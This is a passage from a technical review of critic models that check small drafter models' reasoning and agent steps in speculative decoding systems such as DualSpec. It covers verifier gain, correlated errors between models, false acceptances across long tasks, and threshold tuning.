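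Pan and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the cut-off, and a lenient one lowers accuracy most when the drafter is weak. When they raised the cut-off from 3 to 7 on a sample of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.3%, and the average time rose from 109 to 262 seconds. On an easier set, where the small model was closer to the large one, accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.7%.

### Checking against the large model's own step

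ConfSpec compares each draft with the large model's own version of the step, and it allows a direct test of small and large judges. Liu and He used the DeepSeek models and the same five problem sets, and varied how confident the small model had to be to make the comparison itself.

| Who compares the two steps | Average accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.9% | 2.17× |
| Small model if at least 80% confident | 72.6% | 1.83× |
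| Small model if at least 90% confident | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Small model if at least 95% confident | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Large model only | 81.8% | 1.42× |

The large model alone solved 82.0%. The first and last rows use the same drafter and the same question, so the 21-point difference comes from the judge. On AIME problems, the difference was 33 points. This is strong evidence that a larger model can judge a weak drafter's steps much better than the drafter itself can.

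However, the judge in this test, unlike DualSpec's critic, always has the large model's own step to compare with. On the same models and problems, the large model's ratings without this reference gave 64.8% or 76.5%, depending on the cut-off. The reference may account for much of this gap, although the questions also differ between the two methods. A critic that compares two steps well could still judge a single step badly.

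Producing the reference also takes a lot of compute, because the large model still writes every step. Running this work in parallel saves time, but adding more candidates soon uses up that saving. When the small model proposed two versions at each step, the speed-up fell from 1.68 to 1.45, and with four versions the system was slower than the large model alone. Accuracy rose by only half a point.

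Exact speculative decoding is a useful benchmark for all these systems because it doesn't reduce accuracy. In Liu and He's tests, a simple form that drafts from phrases already in the text sped up the DeepSeek model 1.45× and the Qwen3 model 1.37×. ConfSpec was faster on DeepSeek (1.68×) but slower on Qwen3 (1.30×), where the exact method was therefore better in both speed and accuracy. Combining the two methods gave speedups of 2.04× on DeepSeek and 1.65× on Qwen3. For a developer who already uses exact speculative decoding, the benefit of a critic is therefore only the additional speed.

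### Recognising good steps or easy questions

A critic's score can look informative even if it carries no information about individual steps. Zhong and colleagues found higher scores in correct runs, but correct runs come mostly from easier questions, so a critic could produce the same pattern just by giving higher scores on easier questions.

Suppose a drafter answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time. A critic gives every step on an easy question a score of 3 and every step on a hard one a score of 0. In 100 runs on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, 120 runs end correctly, and their average score is 90 × 3/120 = 2.25. The 80 failed runs average 10 × 3/80 = 0.38. The scores separate correct runs from failed ones well, but they don't distinguish between steps on the same question.

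Such a critic would help somewhat in DualSpec by sending hard questions to the large model. But a system could make that choice once, when the question arrives, instead of checking every step. The critic would also never stop a bad search on an easy question.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, describe a test that removes this shortcut. They sample several candidates for the next step from the same prefix, which is the question plus all the steps so far. For each candidate, they estimate V, the chance that the drafter will reach the right answer if it continues from there. The critic passes if

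average V of the accepted candidates > average V of all candidates

All the candidates share the same question and history, so detecting a hard question or an earlier mistake doesn't help the critic choose between them. Suppose four candidates have V values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.70. A critic that rejects only the last one raises the average to 0.87, while a critic that detects only the question's difficulty treats all four alike and leaves the average unchanged.

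V is hard to measure. Xiong and colleagues estimate it by letting the drafter finish the problem up to 16 times from the same point. In the run they examined most closely, a typical step changed V by only about 0.05, and detecting a change that small would take roughly 1,600 attempts from before the step and 1,600 from after it. Some differences are larger. Among 27 candidates from one prefix, the median V was 0.94, but two had a V of 0.5 or less. Across three models, between 6.0% and 11.5% of candidates were clearly worse than the best one available. A good critic should therefore accept most steps and reject a few.

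Self-Step Rejection trains a critic to do this. The critic is the drafter with a small set of added weights that the system switches on only for judging. Its score is the logit of "+" minus the logit of "−", the same form as DualSpec's margin. The training examples come from mathematics problems. In each run, the first step at which V has clearly fallen by more than 30% from its starting value is labelled bad. Later steps get no label, since any problem with them may come from that step. Further training rewards the critic first for ranking good candidates above bad ones from the same prefix, and then for correct final answers.

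After a rejection, the drafter tries again from the same point. Retrying could help even if the critic rejected steps at random, so Xiong and colleagues included random rejection as a control. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems and the number of tokens used relative to a single attempt.

| Drafter | Single attempt | Random rejection | Self-Step Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
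| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14×) | 64.6% (1.21×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.5% (1.40×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14×) | 66.8% (1.28×) |

Random rejection had no effect on the first model and hurt the second. For the third, it produced about a third of the gain that might otherwise have been credited entirely to the critic. The trained critic beat random rejection by 6.5 to 10.1 points but used slightly more tokens.

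The critic for Qwen3-14B passed the same-prefix test, accepting steps whose average V was 0.12 higher than that of the average candidate from the same prefix. Xiong and colleagues also found that other scores could separate good steps from bad ones across a mixed set of problems and still do poorly within a single prefix. When they left out training on pairs from the same prefix, final accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%.

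These results show that a difference between two logits can pick out bad steps after training for that purpose, but not that DualSpec's margin does so, because DualSpec's critic is a larger model without that training and judges searches and visits instead of mathematics. Self-Step Rejection also only has the same drafter retry a rejected step, so its gain depends on rejecting the right steps, while DualSpec can gain from any step the large model takes over.

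A same-prefix test of DualSpec would start from one research record, sample several searches and run the agent to the end many times from each. Sixteen runs per search would leave a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points in V, and each run could take minutes. A random-rejection test would take less compute. The system would send a random 20% of its steps to the large model, and researchers would compare its final accuracy with its accuracy when the critic chooses the 20%. This test would still need more than GAIA's 103 questions, because a difference of less than about ten points on that many questions could easily be chance.

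## Which errors a stronger critic catches

The same critic can reject most of one drafter's errors and accept most of another's, so it has no single correct-rejection rate. The largest measurements of this variation come from whole answers to questions with known solutions, where researchers can check every verdict.

### Weak drafters make errors that show

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that required reasoning about ordinary text. Each critic wrote an explanation before giving its verdict.

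Most critics accepted most right answers regardless of which model wrote them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on the model that wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, and nearly all the other critics showed the same trend. Strong models mostly fail on harder problems, which might have explained the difference, so Zhou and colleagues compared the models' answers only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

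One problem shows how this happens. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2, with probability 1/36, or both pick odd primes, with probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the odd sums to the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, reasoned correctly from there, and arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, even though it had solved the same problem when judging Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

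A critic that can solve a problem can therefore still miss an error in a consistent solution. To see whether the example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another model search wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing conclusions. Fewer of the wrong answers had such flaws when the model that wrote them was more capable. The similarity between the two Qwen models, which come from the same developer, may contribute to the fall from 68% to 17%, but it can't explain a trend that appears with nearly every critic.

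A better drafter makes fewer errors, but the critic misses a larger share of them. Suppose a weak drafter is wrong 40 times in 100 and a strong one 15 times. If the critic rejects 68% of the weak drafter's errors and 17% of the strong one's, it lets through about 13 errors from the weak drafter and 12 from the strong one. In a real test on 181 moderately difficult mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B's, but the gap narrowed to 2.5 points among the answers GPT-4o accepted.

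In DualSpec, Zhong and colleagues found that their 30-billion-parameter drafter needed fewer interventions than their 8-billion-parameter one, which they attribute to the larger model's greater ability. Some of the difference could also come from the critic missing more of the larger model's errors. The intervention rate alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Hard problems mainly cause false rejections

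Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. As problems got harder, critics rejected more correct answers. Their success at catching wrong answers showed no clear trend, except that two critics trained to reason at length caught more errors on easier problems.

The false rejections often happened because the critics solved the problem themselves and compared results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls to choose from and two of them have the right colour, so the answer is 1/3. A model with 3 billion parameters got this right. GPT-4o, as the critic, counted the same two balls out of six, but then said the answer should be 1/5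 and rejected the solution. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake of this kind in its own working.

On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a critic worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, and the critic always chooses a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its correct-acceptance rate is 0% and its correct-rejection rate is about 50%, for an average of 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

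Models that solved more problems were also better judges overall, but the benefit was smaller than one might expect and depended on the difficulty of the problems. The table gives approximate figures for mathematics problems. Judging accuracy is the average of the correct-acceptance and correct-rejection rates.

| Problems, by how often the 15 models solved them | Critic | Problems the critic solves itself | Judging accuracy |
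|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 70% |
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen3-32B | 60% | 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | A less able model | 50% | 70% |
| 40–50% (medium) | Qwen3-32B | 80% | 75% |

Across a wider range of hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off near 65%. On hard questions in the other two subjects, more capable critics were no better at judging. Even on medium-difficulty problems, critics that were 30 points better at solving were only about 5 points better at judging.

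This is consistent with the large judge's clear advantage in Liu and He's tests, where the judge always had a second version of the step to compare. Zhou and colleagues think the plateau occurs because none of their models could reliably solve these problems. A newer model that can solve them might judge them much better, and would reach its own plateau on harder ones.

Working alone, one of DualSpec's two critics, the larger MiroThinker model, answers more than twice as many GAIA questions correctly as the other, Qwen3-32B. If the pattern carries over, Qwen3-32B should reject more good drafts, which would slow the system but not necessarily make it less accurate. However, final scores are only a rough guide, because a single search can be easy to judge even when the whole question is hard.

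### Verifier gain

Two critics can be right equally often and still differ greatly in usefulness. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure what they call verifier gain:

gain = precision − the author's accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Let a be the author's accuracy, t the critic's correct-acceptance rate and f its false-acceptance rate. Then

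precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Suppose the author is right 60% of the time. A lenient critic accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. A strict critic accepts only 60% of the right answers but rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 57 | 36 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 69% | 68% |
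| Precision | 67.1% | 81.8% |
| Verifier gain | 7.1 points | 21.8 points |

The strict critic gives slightly fewer correct verdicts, but its gain is three times as large. The gain is the improvement from letting the answering model try again until the critic accepts an answer, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted the actual improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

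In DualSpec, each rejection adds a large-model step, so a stricter critic slows the system down, which verifier gain doesn't measure. The lenient critic would reject 15 of the 100 drafts and the strict one 56. If drafting and checking together take 0.3 of the time of a large-model step, as in the earlier running-time example, the lenient critic makes the system 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone, and the strict one makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

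### Critics accept errors that resemble their own

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They grouped the pairs of critic and answering model by whether the critic judged its own answers, those of another model in its family, or those of a model from a different family. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judging an 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, counts as a same-family pair. As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the critics reasoned before they gave a verdict.

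Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. This difference was wider for models that solved more problems, which accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35.4 percentage points and made them better critics of other families, but reduced the gain when they judged themselves.

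One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a Qwen3 answer have usually been missed in one check by the same model, so a second check finds little.

Critics also accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when the two models' solutions were more alike. Lu and colleagues measured this resemblance by turning each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They found the same pattern when they measured resemblance by the probability the critic assigned to the other model's text. Both results are correlations, and models that write alike may also have similar abilities, so style may not be the only cause.

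A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers may also be more likely to accept errors from a related model. If it makes the same mistake as the drafter, the two answers match and the draft passes. This would happen often only if models tend to make the same mistakes, and several groups have found that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

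In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same fixed claims. Their errors had a correlation of 0.25, and both models were wrong on 13.3% of the false claims. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar average correlation of 0.21 between pairs in a group of ten judges.

A correlation of 0.25 between the drafter's errors and the critic's can make a critic with a good overall record much less reliable on the drafts it needs to reject. Suppose each model is wrong about 20% of the facts in a task. If their errors were independent, the critic would also be wrong about 20% of the facts the drafter got wrong. With a correlation of 0.25, it would be wrong about 40% of them.

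Strong models can make increasingly similar mistakes and still be the best critics of models from other families, as Lu and colleagues found. A better critic makes fewer mistakes in total, even if it shares a larger fraction of the remaining ones with the model it checks.

### Reasoning is easier to check than recall

The type of task also affects how much a check helps. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on common sense, social science and specialised natural science than on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, and logic puzzles in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition.

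A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check because the critic only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. A critic can't judge an answer about a historical date unless it knows the date. Matrix multiplication, although it is mathematics, was also hard to check, like factual recall, because the critic has to redo much of the calculation.

Web research requires both kinds of judgement. The critic can find a repeated query by comparing lines in the record, much as it would check a Sudoku row. Judging whether an unopened page is likely to have the answer depends more on what the critic already knows. This is another reason to expect the critic to help little when the agent chooses a new page.

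### What this suggests for DualSpec

In all three of DualSpec's pairs, the critic and the small drafter come from the same model family. For searches, the findings suggest that the wide gap in ability should make the drafter's errors easier to catch, but that the shared family should make the critic more likely to accept them. Lu and colleagues' same-family results average over models of many sizes, so they don't show which effect is stronger when a large model checks a much smaller one from its own family.

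For most visits, the critic checks a draft it wrote itself. The drafter and critic are the same model, with the same ability, and the decision relies on knowledge, all of which suggest that the critic will catch few errors. The drafts may still contain detectable errors, because the large model writes them without reasoning and so skips the kind of self-check that leaves few in Qwen3's answers. But the critic doesn't reason either, which limits what it can find. The check on visits may therefore do little beyond stopping repeat visits. This may have little effect on DualSpec's accuracy, because the large model's page choices barely changed the GAIA score when Zhong and colleagues tested them without the small model's searches. The agent answered one more question correctly with the MiroThinker models and one fewer with the Qwen3 models.

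A developer could make the critic and drafter less alike on searches by using a small drafter from another model family, without adding a model to the system. Zhong and colleagues did not test such a pair, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

All of this is inference, because both large studies tested whole answers and let the critic reason before its verdict, while DualSpec's critic gives a one-word verdict on an action whose result it hasn't seen. Some effects could be weaker without written reasoning. A critic that can't write out its own solution has less opportunity to reject a good draft because of a mistake in that solution, but it also loses the chance to find an error by recalculating. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models giving immediate verdicts were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. This gives some support to the effect of the ability gap,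 although that test also used whole answers.

### Human labels for agents' steps

There is less direct evidence on agents' steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 agent runs, a quarter of them on GAIA questions. Two people separately labelled every step in each run as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps before settling their differences.

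Three strong models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of the steps. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the human annotators could see the models' suggestions as they worked. The 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges tended to favour positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

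Fan and colleagues' judges read the entire run, including what happened after each step. DualSpec's critic has a harder task because it must evaluate an action before it runs. A sensible search that returns nothing useful may count as neutral in hindsight, but no critic can predict that result with certainty. DualSpec's critic also has no neutral verdict, although 10.2% of the steps in failed GAIA runs and 6.7% in successful ones were neutral.

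DualSpec's scores were higher in correct runs, but a critic that detects only whether a run is going well would misjudge many individual steps. Fan and colleagues labeled 12.4% of the steps in successful GAIA runs as wrong and 27.1% of the steps in failed runs as correct. The second figure would probably be higher if they had not also counted later steps as wrong when those steps depended on an earlier mistake.

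### When a critic makes an agent worse

Letting a critic's verdicts control what an agent does can do more harm than good. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service, where a wrong action might refund the wrong purchase. Qwen3-32B proposed each action, and a critic judged it from the information available at that point. If the critic rejected the action, Qwen3-32B received the critic's explanation and revised it. The table shows average success over four types of service.

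| Critic | Tasks completed in a single run | Tasks completed in all of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained critic, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three prompted critics made the agent worse, mainly because they rejected valid actions. Of every 100 actions GPT-4.1 judged, about 71 were valid, and it accepted only 24 of those, or about 34%. The trained critics accepted 82% and 85% of valid actions and caught faulty ones about as often as GPT-4.1 did.

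DualSpec is less exposed to this problem for two reasons. A false rejection brings in the large model with full reasoning, whereas in Saeidi and colleagues' system it pushes the original agent to change a correct action. DualSpec also has an adjustable threshold, τ. If GPT-4.1 scored valid actions higher than faulty ones but was too strict overall, lowering τ would recover many of the valid actions.

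The trained critics learned from 2,500 runs on retail tasks. Larger models labelled each action, sometimes with access to the correct sequence of actions, which the trained critics never saw. The labels covered three types of fault: details with no basis in the conversation, breaches of the company's rules, and the wrong choice of tool. The trained critics were much better than GPT-4.1 at catching unsupported details but had little or no advantage on the other two. They also made the agent more consistent across repeated runs without improving its success in a single run.

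Size alone did not make a model a good critic of actions. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) also found that training mattered in simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent proposed 16 actions, the critic examined each one five times, and the system chose the action with the best average verdict. An untrained critic gave no benefit. Success was 64% with it and 65% without it on one benchmark, and 44% either way on another. A trained critic raised success to 71% and 49%, respectively.

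But the untrained critic was no stronger than the agent. Both started as the same 3-billion-parameter model, and only the agent was trained for the tasks. So the result shows that an untrained critic can be useless, but not whether a large critic would help a small drafter. The trained critic also raised the success rate of an untrained 72-billion-parameter agent from 30% to 38%, so a critic with relevant training can help even when it is far smaller than the drafter.

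Singhi and colleagues trained their critic on invented failures, such as picking up the wrong object or trying to use a microwave without opening it first. In one test, the agent had to move a "sports object" and proposed picking up a sponge, and the critic rejected the action. Given only the text, without the camera image, the critic did equally well on the first benchmark and only slightly worse on the second, probably because the agent's written reasoning described the scene. A critic that relies on this description would have trouble noticing that the agent had misread the scene.

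### Looking for evidence against an action

A model can sometimes catch its own errors if it gathers new evidence before giving a verdict. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across nine simulated apps. Qwen3.5-27B both proposed and checked the actions, and it checked only those that would change something, such as a payment.

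The model first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It completes this list before looking for evidence in earlier results or through new read-only actions. If it confirms any of the possible errors, it drops the action and drafts another. Possible errors that it can't confirm or rule out in advance don't block the action.

Oh and colleagues compared this with a method that also looks things up, but to find evidence for the action. The table shows the share of tasks completed on AppWorld's harder test set.

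| Check before the action | Model reasons at length | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Evidence for the action | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Evidence against the action | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The supporting-evidence method's original developers reported 69.8% for it, which still leaves a gap of about 15 points. Since one model played both roles, the gain can't come from a stronger critic. The gain also shows that self-checking need not be as weak as it was in Lu and colleagues' tests when the model can look up new facts and has specific possible errors to check for.

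This kind of check is much slower than a one-word verdict, because the model writes out its suspicions and may run several lookups for a single action. But it can catch errors that the existing record does not reveal. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, and the payment requests look correct, but one guest had cancelled in a message the agent had not read.

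## How wrong steps are accepted, and what follows

A critic that accepts almost everything can look accurate when most drafts are good. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found this pattern in judges of programming feedback. They had 14 models comment on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students to help the students fix them. The same models then judged the comments valid or invalid, writing an analysis before each verdict. To establish the correct verdicts, people labelled about 6,000 comments from six of the models.

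Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments and accepted the fewest valid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so overall accuracy depends mostly on how often a judge accepts valid ones. The table shows accuracy for that share of invalid comments and for an even split.

| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Accuracy, 7.5% invalid | Accuracy, 50% invalid |
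|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical model | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

A developer who selected for accuracy on the original mix would choose a program that always answers "valid" over the judge that caught the most errors.

Comments on code are finished outputs rather than agents' actions, and critics aren't always lenient. In Saeidi and colleagues' customer-service tests, GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the valid actions. A developer therefore has to measure how often a particular critic accepts wrong actions and how often it rejects valid ones on the task at hand.

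### How false acceptances add up

Suppose 85 of every 100 drafts are good, and the critic accepts 95% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. It accepts about 81 good drafts and 6 bad ones, so 6% of all steps are false acceptances and about 7% of accepted drafts are bad. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in a 30-step task is

1 − (1 − 0.06)^30 ≈ 84%

Only the correct-rejection rate changes in the next table.

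| Bad drafts rejected | False acceptances per 100 steps | Share of accepted drafts that are bad | Average number in 30 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.25 | 12.2% | 3.4 | 97% |
| 60% | 6 | 6.9% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 9% |

A critic that catches 90% of bad drafts still lets at least one through in more than a third of long tasks. The large model also makes errors when it redoes the rejected steps. The critic sends it about 18 drafts in 100, and if it gets a tenth of those steps wrong, it adds 1.8 bad steps per 100, more than the 1.5 that the critic let through.

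Steps are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the false-acceptance rate per step is 1% on half of all tasks and 11% on the other half. The average is 6%, but the chance of at least one false acceptance is 26% on the easy tasks and 97% on the hard ones, or about 61% overall. Fewer tasks go wrong than if steps were independent, but those that do contain more errors. Errors also cluster within a run, since a wrong date in one step can lead to several searches that rely on it.

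A false acceptance doesn't have to ruin the task. If a search returns nothing relevant, the agent can see that and try another. If later steps repair half of the false acceptances, the chance that at least one remains after 30 steps at the 6% rate falls from 84% to 60%. If they repair nine in ten, it falls to 17%. Zhong and colleagues rely on this kind of recovery when they argue that an agent's intermediate decisions tolerate approximation. The GAIA score didn't change when a small model wrote the searches, which supports their argument.

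An agent can correct a wrong step only if it has some sign that the step was wrong. In the earlier concert-hall example, the conductor of the wrong concert would look like a good answer. A final answer also has no later step to correct it, and an agent that has sent a payment may be unable to get it back.

### Ordinary ways past the critic

A critic that checks only whether each sentence follows from the one before can accept fluent reasoning built on a false premise. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a consistent but wrong probability calculation that passed in this way. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that some wrong answers convince almost every judge. The data cover 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight models. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the answers, but a third of the answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. If the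 judges had erred independently at the 51% rate, at least six would have accepted the same answer in only about 15% of cases. The cause could be the answers' plausibility, weaknesses that the judges share, or both.

The drafter's reasoning can help DualSpec's critic find a false premise, as in the example of the hall's opening year, but it also justifies the search, which may lead the critic to accept a bad one. A developer could test which effect is larger by having the critic score the same labelled searches with and without the reasoning.

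Sometimes the critic can't find the error because the necessary fact isn't in the context. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini, 30 in the simulated apps of AppWorld and 30 in ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks. In 11 of the AppWorld failures, the agent had never fetched the information it needed. In one case, it had to delete a payment card from several apps, but it deleted the card from one and never checked whether the others stored it. A critic that read only the record of that run would have had no evidence that they did.

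In another 10 AppWorld failures, the information was in the record but the agent's action contradicted it. In ALFWorld, the information was missing in 8 failures and overlooked in 20. A critic could in principle catch overlooked facts, but Jiang and colleagues note that these facts often lie many steps back or deep inside a long tool response, where a critic can miss them too. The samples are small, and a language model labelled the AppWorld failures.

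A critic can also answer its question correctly and still accept a mistake, as DualSpec's critic could with the wrong date in the concert-hall search. Raising τ may not help, because the critic may score that search higher than a correct query that resembles an earlier one, in which case the stricter threshold would reject the correct query first. Changing the question isn't a complete solution either, since Jain and colleagues asked judges directly about validity and still found them lenient.

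### Redrafting until something passes

Some systems respond to a rejection by asking the same drafter to try again, which gives bad drafts more chances to pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming, with a fixed set of tests in place of a critic. Models wrote up to 200 solutions per task, and the first to pass the basic tests became the answer. A larger set of tests then showed whether that answer was correct.

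More attempts can't make an accepted solution more trustworthy, because each attempt faces the same imperfect check. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than GPT-4o with one attempt. False acceptances also became more common in later attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, leaving hard ones, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

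Iyengar later derived an exact formula for this kind of process. Let a be the chance that a draft is good, t the correct-acceptance rate and f the false-acceptance rate. The chance that the critic accepts any one draft is s = a·t + (1 − a)·f. With up to N independent drafts, the chance of ending with a good one is

(a·t/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a·t/s, the share of accepted drafts that are good. The table applies the formula to the critic from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of good drafts and 40% of bad ones.

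| Step | Drafts allowed | Ends with a good draft | Ends with a bad draft | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (85% of drafts good) | 1 | 80.8% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| Easy (85% of drafts good) | 5 | 93.1% | 6.9% | Almost 0% |
| Hard (20% of drafts good) | 1 | 19.0% | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| Hard (20% of drafts good) | 5 | 36.2% | 61.0% | 2.8% |

Redrafting mostly recovers good drafts on the easy step, but it nearly doubles the chance of a false acceptance on the hard step. A single rejection on the hard step would have been a useful signal to bring in a better model.

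DualSpec avoids this problem because a rejected step goes to the large model, whose replacement runs without another check. A system with no fallback has the opposite problem if it allows only one attempt. Iyengar analysed a software-repair agent whose critic gives each repair a probability of Yes. Requiring a probability of at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct repairs and nothing replaced them. It was best to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

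Changing the drafter can also change the error rates. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weak model's passing programs were more likely to be wrong, because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is only about 3%.

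A developer can adjust a scoring critic's acceptance threshold for each drafter, which fixed tests don't allow. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter drafter more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each drafter, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so. A developer who replaces the drafter should therefore refit the threshold τ, even if the critic and the task stay the same.

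### Correcting the overall error rate

A developer who knows a critic's two error rates can estimate how many drafts are good without labelling them all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. If A is the share of drafts that the critic accepts, then

share of good drafts = (A − f)/(t − f)

In the running example, the critic accepts 86.75% of drafts, so the estimate is (0.8675 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.85, which is correct. The rates t and f come from a human-labelled sample. If that sample had 100 good and 100 bad drafts, the margin of error under Lee and colleagues' method would be about seven percentage points either way. They reduce it by labelling a few drafts of each kind first, then putting the remaining effort into whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

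Jain and colleagues fit a related model to all 14 judges at once. Given human labels for five models' comments, it estimated the share of the sixth model's comments that were valid, with a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points. Without labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. Labeling the five models' comments took about 200 hours of work.

The correction adds no false rejections and no delay to a running agent, but it doesn't stop any bad steps. It can show that about 6 of the 87 accepted drafts are bad, but not which ones. Its main use is monitoring, because a falling estimate can warn the developer that drafts have become worse.

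The estimate is sensitive to small errors when the critic accepts many wrong steps. If t is 0.96 and f is 0.75, an error of one point in the acceptance rate changes the estimate by almost five points. The formula also assumes that t and f stay the same as the mix of drafts changes, although both can vary with the drafter and the task.

### Vetoes and panels

A developer can make a group of lenient judges stricter by letting a minority reject a draft. Jain and colleagues marked a comment invalid if at least 4 of their 14 judges rejected it. This rule rejected 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% under a simple majority. It also rejected 4.5% of valid comments and required 14 judgements per comment.

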